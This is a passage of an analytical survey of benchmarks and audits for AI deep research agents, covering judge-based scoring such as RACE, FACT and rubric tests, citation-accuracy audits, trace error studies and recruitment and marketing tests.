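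3. The judge reads the report next to a stored reference report and scores both on every criterion. Each report's total is *S* = Σ_d *W*_d Σ_k *w*_d,k *s*_d,k, where *s*_d,k is its score on one criterion.
4. The final score is the report's share of the two totals: *S*_report / (*S*_report + *S*_reference).

Suppose the task is to recommend a commuter bike and the judge scores from 0 to 10. The numbers below are invented.

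| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Depth | 0.30 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.25 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.35** | **8.00** |

The report scores 7.35 / (7.35 + 8.00) = 0.479, which the leaderboard would show as 47.9. A report with a 10 on everything would get only 10 / (10 + 8.00) = 0.556, or 55.6.

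Scores therefore cluster around 50, where a one-point difference corresponds to about 4% of the judge's total rating for the reference report. Du and colleagues liken scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100, but under their formula a report that scores 45 has 82% of the reference's total (0.45 / 0.55).

The reference reports came from Google's Deep Research as of April 2025, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's product then ranked first with 48.88, ahead of OpenAI's (46.98), Perplexity's (42.25) and xAI's DeeperSearch (40.24). One would expect a product to score near 50 when compared with its own earlier work.

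RACE does not check facts, so a fluent report with invented figures could score well unless the judge happened to notice them. Before judging, the software cleans up the citations, because Du and colleagues found that long or complicated ones can distort the judge's scores.

### FACT: do the cited pages support the claims?

The second score in DeepResearch Bench, FACT, covers some of what RACE leaves out. A language model extracts each statement in the report that has a citation, along with the cited web address, and merges repeats of the same fact. The software downloads the page, and the model decides whether it supports the statement. If a report has *n* unique pairs of statement and address, and the pages support *s* of them, then

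citation accuracy = *s* / *n*

and the number of *effective citations* is *s*. A bike report with 40 such pairs, 32 of them supported, has a citation accuracy of 80% and 32 effective citations.

The last column of the following table is an estimate from the two published figures.

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
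| Gemini Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.4% | 111.2 | about 25 |
| OpenAI deep research | 46.98 | 78.0% | 40.8 | about 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 90.2% | 31.3 | about 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.67 | 93.7% | 32.5 | about 2 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 40.24 | 83.6% | 8.2 | about 2 |

Gemini's reports had by far the most supported citations and also the most unsupported ones. A reader who has to check every claim might prefer Perplexity's shorter list, but Perplexity's RACE score is more than six points lower than Gemini's. FACT also ignores claims without a citation and accepts a claim that matches its cited page even if the page is wrong. Sentence-by-sentence citation audits examine these problems in more detail.

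### Agreement with human experts

Du and colleagues tested whether RACE matches human opinion by having people with master's degrees and relevant expertise grade four agents' reports on the 50 Chinese tasks. Three people graded each task. The simplest measure is pairwise agreement, which is how often the judge and an expert prefer the same report in a pair. Four reports make six pairs per task, so there were 300 pairs and, with three experts for each, 900 comparisons between the judge and an expert.

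| Method | Pairwise agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Judge gives an overall score, without RACE | 58.9% |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.6% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE with the two reports in swapped positions | 69.6% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.1% |
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| One expert with another | 68.4% |

Writing criteria for each task helped, and so did comparing with a reference. Removing all the weights hardly mattered, changing the net result by 2 comparisons out of 900.

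The full method agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. In the conference version of their paper, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) called their methods "highly aligned with expert judges." However, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and the judge disagreed with an expert on nearly three pairs in ten. The experts' low agreement with each other is also an easy standard to match.

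The team also reported a 99.5% correlation between the judge's average score for each agent and the experts' average. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only four agents, and even the crude method in the first row of the table reached 98.9%.

On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts disagreed so much that a standard measure of their agreement was negative. A score on one of these tasks measures closeness to opinions that the experts did not share. Du and colleagues left these tasks out of two further correlations, which came to about 60%. The study did not test agreement on the English tasks.

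### What happens when the judge changes

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not remain available. In May 2026, after Google announced that it would withdraw the model, the benchmark's maintainers tested three replacements on the same 200 human-graded reports. Their code page, *DeepResearch Bench*, gives the results:

| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Correlation of agents' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the original paper | 71.3% | 99.5% |
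| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.0% | 86.8% |

The maintainers chose GPT-5.5 as the judge. It agreed with individual experts slightly more often than the old judge did but matched the experts' average view of the four agents less well. The maintainers report that all three candidates exceeded the rate at which experts agreed with each other, 68.78%, by 1.3 to 3 points. Those margins are based on each candidate's overall score, which is the average of pairwise agreement and three correlations. On pairwise agreement alone, the margins are 2.2 to 4.2 points.

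Although the three candidate judges are about equally good at predicting the experts, their scores are not interchangeable. In the bike example, if a second judge also gave the report 7.35 but gave the reference only 6.50, the report would score 7.35 / 13.85, or 53.1 instead of 47.9. A developer who switched judges could seem to gain five points and overtake the reference with the same report.

For this reason, the maintainers put the scores from the two judges on separate leaderboards. They planned to regrade the agents in the original paper, but other developers had to resubmit their reports to appear on the new leaderboard. The old and new judges come from different companies, both of which compete on the benchmark. A RACE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

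### Rubrics: separate criteria in place of a comparison

Tests that use a rubric need no reference report, because the judge checks each criterion separately. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 criteria written by people with relevant expertise, an average of 26 per task. It uses three grades, so a report can earn partial credit on a criterion. If a partly met criterion earned half credit, a report that fully met 15 of 26 equally important criteria and partly met 6 would score 18 / 26, or 69%.

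*ResearchRubrics* also found that the design of a rubric affects how well an LLM judge agrees with people. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) notes that criteria chosen by a language model can differ from what human experts would look for, and that when people write broad criteria, such as whether a report discusses the main risks, a report can pass with claims that sound right but are false. The benchmark instead takes 9,430 yes-or-no criteria from articles by experts, and each criterion specifies content that the report must contain.

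*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to 44,102 rubrics for 144 tasks, or about 306 per task. Software generates all of them. It starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links for up to three steps and builds a tree of related topics. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 selects ten branches of the tree, writes a research question about their common theme, and turns every link between two topics into a rubric. The agent being tested sees only the question.

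The tree makes it possible to measure two kinds of coverage. Imagine a question about coffee and two reports that each meet ten rubrics. One report makes a single point about each of ten branches, such as farming, trade and brewing. The other traces the trade branch in detail, from export quotas to the collapse of an agreement and its effect on farmers. A simple count would give them equal scores, but the first has more *breadth* and the second more *depth*. The overall score for a task is

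*S* = √(*B* × *D*)

so a report with a breadth of 20% and a depth of 80% gets 40%, not 50%. Only a fully satisfied rubric counts. If a report skips a link in the middle of a chain, the points beyond it earn reduced credit toward depth.

| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with search | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 |
| Grok 4.5 with search | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 |
| o3 Deep Research | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 |
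| Qwen3.8 Max, searching only Wikipedia | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 |
| Qwen3.8 Max with search | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 |

Claude Opus 5 clearly led the 16 agents with 57.04%, but that score doesn't mean its reports were 57% complete in any ordinary sense, because the agent isn't told which 306 relationships the judge will look for, and a good answer could include other facts. A report that gave each relationship a 20-word sentence would run to about 6,100 words before any introduction or conclusion.

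The choice of Wikipedia also seems to matter. Qwen3.8 Max scored 11 points higher when it searched a stored copy of Wikipedia than when it searched the web with its maker's tool. The two setups also differ in workflow and search budget, so Wikipedia may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that draws on better sources than Wikipedia has no advantage here and may lose credit.

Huang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and got a macro-F1 of 0.893, which is the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict. LLM judges seem much more reliable at checking whether a report contains a particular fact than at deciding which of two reports is better. But facts are only part of a report, so a list of 306 relationships with no argument could get a perfect score.

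### A harder test, built as a grid

In May 2026 Xie and colleagues argued that existing benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the best deep research products. They relied mainly on the high scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for their own products. The argument is strong for GAIA, where the top score is above 93%, and for BrowseComp. It is weaker for DeepResearch Bench, whose scores are relative to a reference and could not approach 100. Later results on DRBench Pro and WANDR also leave plenty of room for improvement.

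DEEPWEB-BENCH has 100 tasks. Each task is a grid with eight companies or other entities as rows and eight questions as columns. In a task on Chinese electric car makers, one column is for gross profit per vehicle. One of the eight questions requires only finding a published figure. Four require a calculation from several figures, two require reasoning about a scenario or a trend, and one tests how the agent handles conflicting or missing sources.

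Every cell earns 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. If no authoritative source supports a figure, "not available" with a justification earns full credit, a wide estimate with an explanation of the method earns 0.5, and any precise figure earns 0. Unlike GAIA's scoring, this rewards an agent for reporting what it cannot find.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the nine models, with 33.37%, and the weakest scored 16.79%. Xie and colleagues attribute 12% to 14% of the errors to failed searches and more than 70% to mistakes in calculation or in handling uncertainty. The stronger models' errors were mostly incomplete calculations. The weaker models' most common error, at 38%, was giving an exact figure that the evidence did not support.

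Those results seem to contradict BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-4.1 could nearly always answer once it had the right documents. The tests differ, though, since BrowseComp-Plus requires finding one hidden fact and DEEPWEB-BENCH uses mostly public company data. Yet GPT-5.5 scored only 37.84% even in the column that required no calculation, so finding figures was still difficult.

GPT-5.5 was the grader and also came first, which raises a concern about bias. On a sample of 200 cells, it agreed with human graders at κ = 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the same correction for chance, ignoring ties, RACE's pairwise agreement would be only about 0.43. Grading is less subjective when each cell has a fixed answer.

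### Length, style and the judge's taste

LLM judges may prefer reports that are long or look polished. One could test this directly by padding a report without adding information and checking whether its score rises. Du and colleagues did not include this test among the variants they compared, so the size of any such preference on DeepResearch Bench is unknown. Their results do show that the judge responds to things other than content, since citation style could distort its scores and swapping the two reports' positions lowered its agreement with experts by nearly 2 points. When it rated reports without a reference, it tended to give them all high marks.

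Some scoring rules favor length even if the judge is impartial. Extra text can raise a DRBench Pro score but not lower it, because the formula doesn't subtract points for padding, repetition or error. DeepSearchQA penalizes surplus items, and ResearchRubrics can include criteria for things a report must not do. RACE counts readability, but a judge may weigh it less than comprehensiveness. Length does not guarantee a high score, though. LongCat's very long report on the labor market scored low.

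Other benchmarks divide the judge's work into smaller parts. *LiveResearchBench* (2025), whose 100 tasks took more than 1,500 hours of human labor, grades coverage, presentation, citations, consistency and depth of analysis with four procedures. This makes it easier to see which quality a score reflects, though readers still have to decide how much each quality matters.

### Do the same systems win everywhere?

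If these tests measured one general ability to do research, the same systems should rank highest on all of them. Hussain and colleagues give scores for three commercial products on DeepResearch Bench and on two tests that use rubrics, HealthBench and ResearchQA-Mini. HealthBench covers health conversations, and ResearchQA-Mini uses scholarly questions drawn from survey articles.

| Product | DeepResearch Bench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
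|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o4-mini version | 46.9 | 54.0 | 79.1 |
| Gemini | 48.9 | 52.5 | 68.8 |
| Perplexity | 42.7 | not tested | 75.1 |

Gemini ranks first on DeepResearch Bench and last on ResearchQA-Mini, 10 points behind OpenAI. Rankings can also differ between tests that grade answer lists and tests that grade reports. Gemini 3 Pro beat o3 Deep Research by 12 points on fully correct answers in DeepSearchQA, which grades answer lists. On DRBench Pro, which grades reports, o3 Deep Research beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro by 49.45 to 45.50. The versions and tools differ, but a newer model would not normally lose to a system that an older model from the same family had beaten.

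Other comparisons are more consistent. In the LongCat team's tests, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini finished in that order on three of four report benchmarks. *DR-Arena*, in which software generates tasks and makes them harder until one agent clearly wins, ranked six agents almost exactly as the public did on Search Arena, a site where people compare answers from AI search systems. The rank correlation was 0.94, which for six agents with no ties means that the rankings differed only in the order of one neighboring pair. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would match that closely or better, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. But Search Arena voters choose the answer they like, and few are likely to check every source first.

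## Audits of citations and of the agents' working records

Several research groups have systematically audited deep research agents. Some compare each claim in a report with the page it cites. Others read the trace, the record of the agent's steps, to find where a run went wrong, which GAIA's scoring does not measure.

### Right answers from flawed runs

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 traces by running three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two open scaffolds on 465 questions from GAIA, xbench-DeepSearch and BrowseComp. They divided each trace into stretches of work with one purpose, such as checking a source. Two language models proposed which stretches contained errors, and two human experts read the whole trace and corrected the proposals. An error had to be a mistaken or unsupported judgment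 that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches and guesses that the agent later dropped did not count.

Such an error appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and in 36.9% (about 500) of those that ended in a right answer. Answer scoring gives full credit to the runs that reached a right answer despite an error.

A trace also shows where a wrong answer began. One question describes a snooker match by the players' high scores, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career. An agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking these details. It then used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional for the loser, although Zhao won that match, and spent its later searches on the referee instead of looking for another match.

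Errors appeared in 2.9% of the stretches the agent spent searching, 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its answer. The search figure is low partly because the study did not count an unsuccessful search as an error. This may explain some of the apparent conflict with BrowseComp-Plus, where finding the evidence was the main difficulty.

Some right answers come from the model's memory rather than the pages the agent retrieved. *SearchAtlas* (2026) found a small group of these among 100 runs in which the agent either followed a good evidence path to a wrong answer or a poor one to a right answer. The researchers selected the runs for this mismatch, so the sample doesn't show how common the mismatch is.

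### System errors and task errors

Yu and colleagues divide errors into two classes. A *system error* is a failure to use tools or reach pages, such as a malformed tool call or a site that blocks automated visitors. A *task error* is a research failure that occurs even though the tools work, such as reading only search snippets or stopping too early. Developers can often fix system errors with clearer tool descriptions and error messages, while task errors require changes to training or to the scaffold's plan.

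To measure system errors, they ran the open model MiroThinker-30B on about 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Software extracted every tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, and GPT-5 classified each step. The table gives the results, published in 2026, as shares of all steps.

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | GAIA, text only | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
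| Any system error | 24.9% | 21.2% | 72.1% | 37.2% |
| Tool does not fit the purpose | 9.3% | 4.6% | 28.1% | 14.9% |
| General tool where a specialized one was needed | 1.5% | 6.9% | 26.7% | 8.4% |
| Site blocked the agent | 8.4% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Questions answered correctly | 17% | 42% | 63% | 73% |

A typical mismatch was an agent pasting a web address into Google search instead of opening the page. Fewer than 3 steps in 1,000 were calls that the software could not parse. According to the paper's text, xbench-DeepSearch had the most system errors, but the paper's figures show far more on GAIA.

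Many of these errors did little harm because the agent then tried something else. It made errors in 72% of its GAIA steps and still answered 63% of the questions. The judge may also have wrongly counted some of the GAIA errors. Yu and colleagues describe an agent with only a search tool and a fetch tool, but the judge's instructions list others, including a Wikipedia lookup. If the agent lacked those tools, the judge counted errors for not using them.

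GPT-5 also looked for task errors in runs by MiroThinker and by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives the number of runs, out of 103 on GAIA and 100 on xbench-DeepSearch.

| | GAIA: MiroThinker | GAIA: GPT-5-mini | xbench: MiroThinker | xbench: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence it had found | 12 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Read only snippets | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Stopped too early | 12 | 41 | 1 | 75 |
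| Followed an irrelevant trail | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrote poor queries | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| No task error | 64 | 53 | 72 | 19 |
| Right answer | 65 | 58 | 73 | 41 |

GPT-5-mini mostly stopped too early, whereas MiroThinker kept going but overlooked evidence. On BrowseComp, poor queries were the most common problem for both models, in 47 and 41 runs out of 100. On xbench-DeepSearch, GPT-5-mini got 41 questions right but had only 19 error-free runs, so at least 22 of its right answers came from runs in which the judge found errors.

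People read a sample of traces to define the categories, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-5's verdicts matched a person's. Yu and colleagues argue that the categories are valid because error-free runs tend to coincide with correct answers. That is weak evidence, since GPT-5 saw the correct answer and its instructions defined success partly as finding information that matched that answer.

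### Ignored contradictions and invented figures

Yu and colleagues ran two open systems on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench and checked the reports for three kinds of task error. A report could have more than one.

| Reports with this error, out of 100 | open-deep-research, on GPT-5 | step-deep-research, on Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
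| Filled gaps with unsupported claims | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |
| RACE score | 53.6 | 48.0 |

Unsupported claims were more than three times as common in the reports from step-deep-research, yet its RACE score was only 5.6 points lower. The two scores alone would not show a developer that step-deep-research mostly needs to stop making up claims, while the other system mostly needs to stay on topic.

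One task asked whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on its region. For the airport in Rapid City, a search result had put direct spending at $295 million, but the report gave $153 million and did not mention the difference. The report also quoted precise job and income figures from studies that the agent could not open.

Agents can also ignore contradictory evidence they have seen. *DRNOISE* (July 2026) added misleading records to the documents an agent searched. It describes three tasks that GPT-5.4 answered correctly without those records and incorrectly with them. In two of the tasks, the agent had already received records that refuted its answer. For example, it named Rook Machining as a supplier although a record showed a shipment due at 11:30 and received at 12:06. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs cannot be used to estimate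 an error rate.

### Which agent introduces a mistake

In a multi-agent system, a claim may pass through several summaries before it reaches the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes back through these handovers. They tested the three open systems that ranked highest on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026, which were Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each wrote reports for 20 of the benchmark's English tasks.

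The method compares each sentence an agent wrote with what that agent had received. GPT-5 mini looks for supporting passages in the agent's inputs, then checks whether those passages had citations and whether the agent kept them. It sorts mistakes into four types:

| Type | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its inputs do not support | Attached a precise statistic to a source that does not contain it |
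| Uncited input reliance | Repeated a claim that had reached it without a citation | Reused a researcher's uncited note on AI in portfolio management |
| Uncited output | Dropped the citation | Paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter without citing it |
| Insufficient citations | Cited only part of the evidence | Cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion AI investment, but not the source for its share of fee income |

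A hallucination in this sense may still be true, and a sentence counted as having no mistake may repeat an earlier agent's error. The next table gives the share of sampled outputs with a mistake, based on 110 to 200 samples per agent.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
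| Researcher, notes from many pages | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter, drafts chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator, writes or edits the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that condensed one page at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summaries, which covered several pages at once, were much worse. The agents also used different models, and TrajectoryKit ran the same small model throughout, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

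Hirsch and colleagues then traced the mistakes in the finished reports back to the agents that made them. The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of them in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. These shares probably overstate its role, because the search works back from the final report and stops at the first agent with a mistake. If a researcher agent invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

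Cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final mistakes in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. Even so, TrajectoryKit's RACE score was competitive with MS-Agent's.

To check the method, people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q. The method's labels matched theirs on 76% of the sentences (κ = 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people).

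The team separately tested two repairs based on this diagnosis: telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. On 50 tasks, each change raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to about 70% and left the RACE score almost unchanged. Each share has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

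### Commercial products in 2025

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited commercial products using results from August 27, 2025. Browser scripts collected answers to 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements, set aside those that did not address the question, and checked the rest against every listed source.

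| Deep research product | Relevant statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations whose source supports the statement | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on GPT-5 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
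| Perplexity | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

ChatGPT's lead is large, but the exact rates are doubtful. The judge set aside nearly 88% of Gemini's statements, which left about three per answer. Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile: most of its citations supported their statements, but almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if the supporting citations were mostly on statements that the judge had set aside. Three of ChatGPT's measures have the same value, 87.5%, which may be a copying error. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%.

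The judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 checks. About 15% of the source pages were unreadable, and a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. Many debate questions were also leading. One was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, which invites a one-sided answer.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), from the phone maker OPPO's AI team, classifies the ways a report can fail. The team took the DeepResearch Bench tasks, made the prompts more detailed, and collected about 1,000 reports from commercial and open systems. Five language models described the failures in their own words, and merging these descriptions left 51 concepts. Over three rounds, experts labeled samples, discussed disagreements, and reduced the concepts to 14 failure types. Reports from two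 systems the team had held back showed no new types.

As of December 2025, 38.8% of the failures found were in writing the report, 33.1% in finding and handling information, and 28.1% in reasoning. The most common single type was inventing professional-sounding but unsupported content, at 18.95%, followed by gathering too little information, at 16.3%. These percentages are shares of all failures, not of reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed well with human experts on the three broad groups, scoring 0.82 and 0.85 for the two systems checked, where 1 is perfect agreement.

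The same paper shows how much a citation score depends on the test. With the longer prompts, Gemini's product scored 57% for citation accuracy on the FACT measure, compared with 81% in the original DeepResearch Bench results, and Perplexity's scored 5%, compared with 90%. The paper attributes the lower scores to harder prompts, but Perplexity's 85-point fall may also reflect a fault in collecting the citations.

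### Citations from newer models

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models in May 2026 on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. All the models used a research agent the team had built. For each citation, software checked whether the link worked, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and supported the claim.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
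|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking only that a link opens and concerns the right subject would therefore miss most of the problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors. The test is strict, since an uncertain verdict counts as a failure and a citation at the end of a passage has to support all the uncited sentences before it.

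More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest the models lose track of which page contained which fact. Longer runs may also produce more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on a laptop. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45% to 58%. But the model still cited only about 40% of the papers it should have.

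*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026) found that 10.7% of the web addresses cited by two commercial deep research products were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The rate for Google's product on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13.3%, which at 113 addresses per question is about 15 invented links per report.

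In June, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 biomedical citations that three open models had made to real papers. One LLM judge rated the cited paper as fully supporting the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supporting it in 46.7% and not supporting it in 15.9%. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%.

### How reliable the auditors are

Having human experts check every citation is too expensive, so most audits use LLM judges, whose settings can change the result. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that showing the checker only the start of a source makes the rate of unsupported claims look several times higher. The paper's checker, set to catch 90% of artificial mismatches, caught only 37% of real claims that people had labeled unsupported.

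*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* states that rates from citation audits can be interpreted only alongside the checker and procedure that produced them.

Finding errors in a whole trace is even harder. Wang and colleagues gave language models 1,000 of their traces and compared the models' findings with the experts'. The models had F1 scores between 22% and 34% and identified the first error in only 10% to 16% of traces. A method that lists the agent's claims and checks the support for each raised F1 to between 48% and 55%, but it still found the first error in less than a quarter of traces. These results are a reason for caution about the error counts of Yu and colleagues, who relied on a single LLM judge.

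An imperfect diagnosis can still help developers. *FINDER* (2026), published in November, used one LLM annotator to find the stage at which each of four models tended to fail, then gave each model written lessons for that stage. Accuracy rose by 3.7 to 19.2 points. The researchers caution that they measured the failure shares under one protocol and that the shares are not established facts.

Commercial products are the hardest to audit because their makers show users only an edited record of each run. The trace studies above therefore used open scaffolds, and auditors of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity had to work from the finished reports. The April 2026 study of web addresses found fewer invented links in OpenAI's product than in Google's. The researchers suspected that OpenAI's system might cite only pages it had visited, but they could not check.

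## Tests and studies drawn from professional work

A report can have accurate citations and still be of little use to the person who asked for it. The most direct evidence of usefulness comes from tests based on people's jobs, and from studies in which professionals compared an agent's work with their own. Most of these studies are small, and many tested products whose models have since changed.

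### xbench's recruitment and marketing tests

For the recruitment test in xbench's professional track, Chen and colleagues collected 50 tasks from headhunters' business and confirmed that an agent could solve each one using public information. There are three types:

- **Company Mapping:** The agent gets a job description and names the companies, teams or schools where a headhunter should look for candidates.
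- **People-to-Info:** The agent gets a person's name and a few facts, and fills in the rest of the person's career.
- **Info-to-People:** The agent gets a description, such as a former chief executive in a certain industry, and finds everyone who fits. It doesn't know how many names to look for.

Recruiters spend more than half their time collecting this kind of information. The test leaves out the rest of the job, such as negotiating salaries, because no program can grade it yet. A person would need more than 20 minutes each for 72% of the tasks.

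One People-to-Info task concerns Ming Li, a Java developer at "Company A." The prompt includes Li's start date there (August 2023) and computer science degree (2014 to 2018). The person who wrote the task held back the rest of Li's public record and turned it into questions for the grader. One question is about what Li achieved at the company, and the stored answer includes raising the click-through rate of a short-video recommendation system by 18%. The agent never sees this question, so its profile has to be complete enough to answer it.

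An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades the profile from 1 to 5 on whether it answers the questions and whether the agent invented jobs or mixed in facts about a different person. A 5 means an accurate answer with nothing invented, and a 1 means a completely wrong answer with invented content. Chen and colleagues convert the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. A grade of 1 apparently becomes 0, since one product averaged 13.3 on one type of task.

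The marketing test has 50 briefs from past advertising campaigns and profiles of 836 influencers. In one brief, the maker of an air fryer has $50,000 and wants 15 influencers in North America, spread across YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The agent returns a list of names. To grade the list, a language model summarizes the influencers that the client chose at the time, writes a rubric describing the ideal one, and scores each recommended person against it. The test measures similarity to the client's choices, not sales, so an agent that proposed a different kind of influencer would lose points even if that person would have sold more air fryers.

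Chen and colleagues tested the products through their ordinary web pages in May 2025.

| Product | Recruitment, average | Company Mapping | People-to-Info | Info-to-People | Marketing, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.5 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 50.8 |
| Perplexity Search | 64.4 | 88.5 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 34.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.4 | 86.5 | 47.2 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 61.4 | 71.3 | 50.1 | 62.9 | 43.5 |
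| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 84.5 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Perplexity Research | 59.1 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 41.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 75.0 | 53.1 | 48.6 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.3 | 75.0 | 42.2 | 34.8 | not tested |
| Grok 3 Search | 47.1 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 13.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.9 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 32.0 |

Most products were good at naming companies and much worse at finding or describing particular people. The paper gives the shares of the three types, in the order of the table's columns, as 44%, 26% and 30%, but the averages of nine of the ten products fit shares of about 28%, 30% and 42%. The recruitment score therefore probably depends most on finding people, the hardest of the three types.

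The judge was also one of the systems being tested, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may have overrated its own answers. They had not yet compared its grades with human grades.

### How the rankings compare with DeepSearch

o3 came first in both professional tests and in the first xbench-DeepSearch ranking, from the same month. The agreement ends there. o4-mini-high, second on DeepSearch, tied for third in recruitment and came sixth in marketing. Grok 3 shared third place on DeepSearch, in its longer DeeperSearch mode, but its ordinary search mode came ninth in recruitment and third in marketing.

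The two professional tests also rank products differently. For the nine products tested on both, the rank correlation is about 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Perplexity Search, for example, came second in recruitment and eighth in marketing.

Longer research did not reliably help. Perplexity's Research mode scored 5 points lower than its ordinary search on recruitment tasks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer process may introduce more invented facts. On marketing tasks, however, Research mode scored 6 points higher. With 50 tasks in each test, either gap could be due to chance.

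### Technology-market fit

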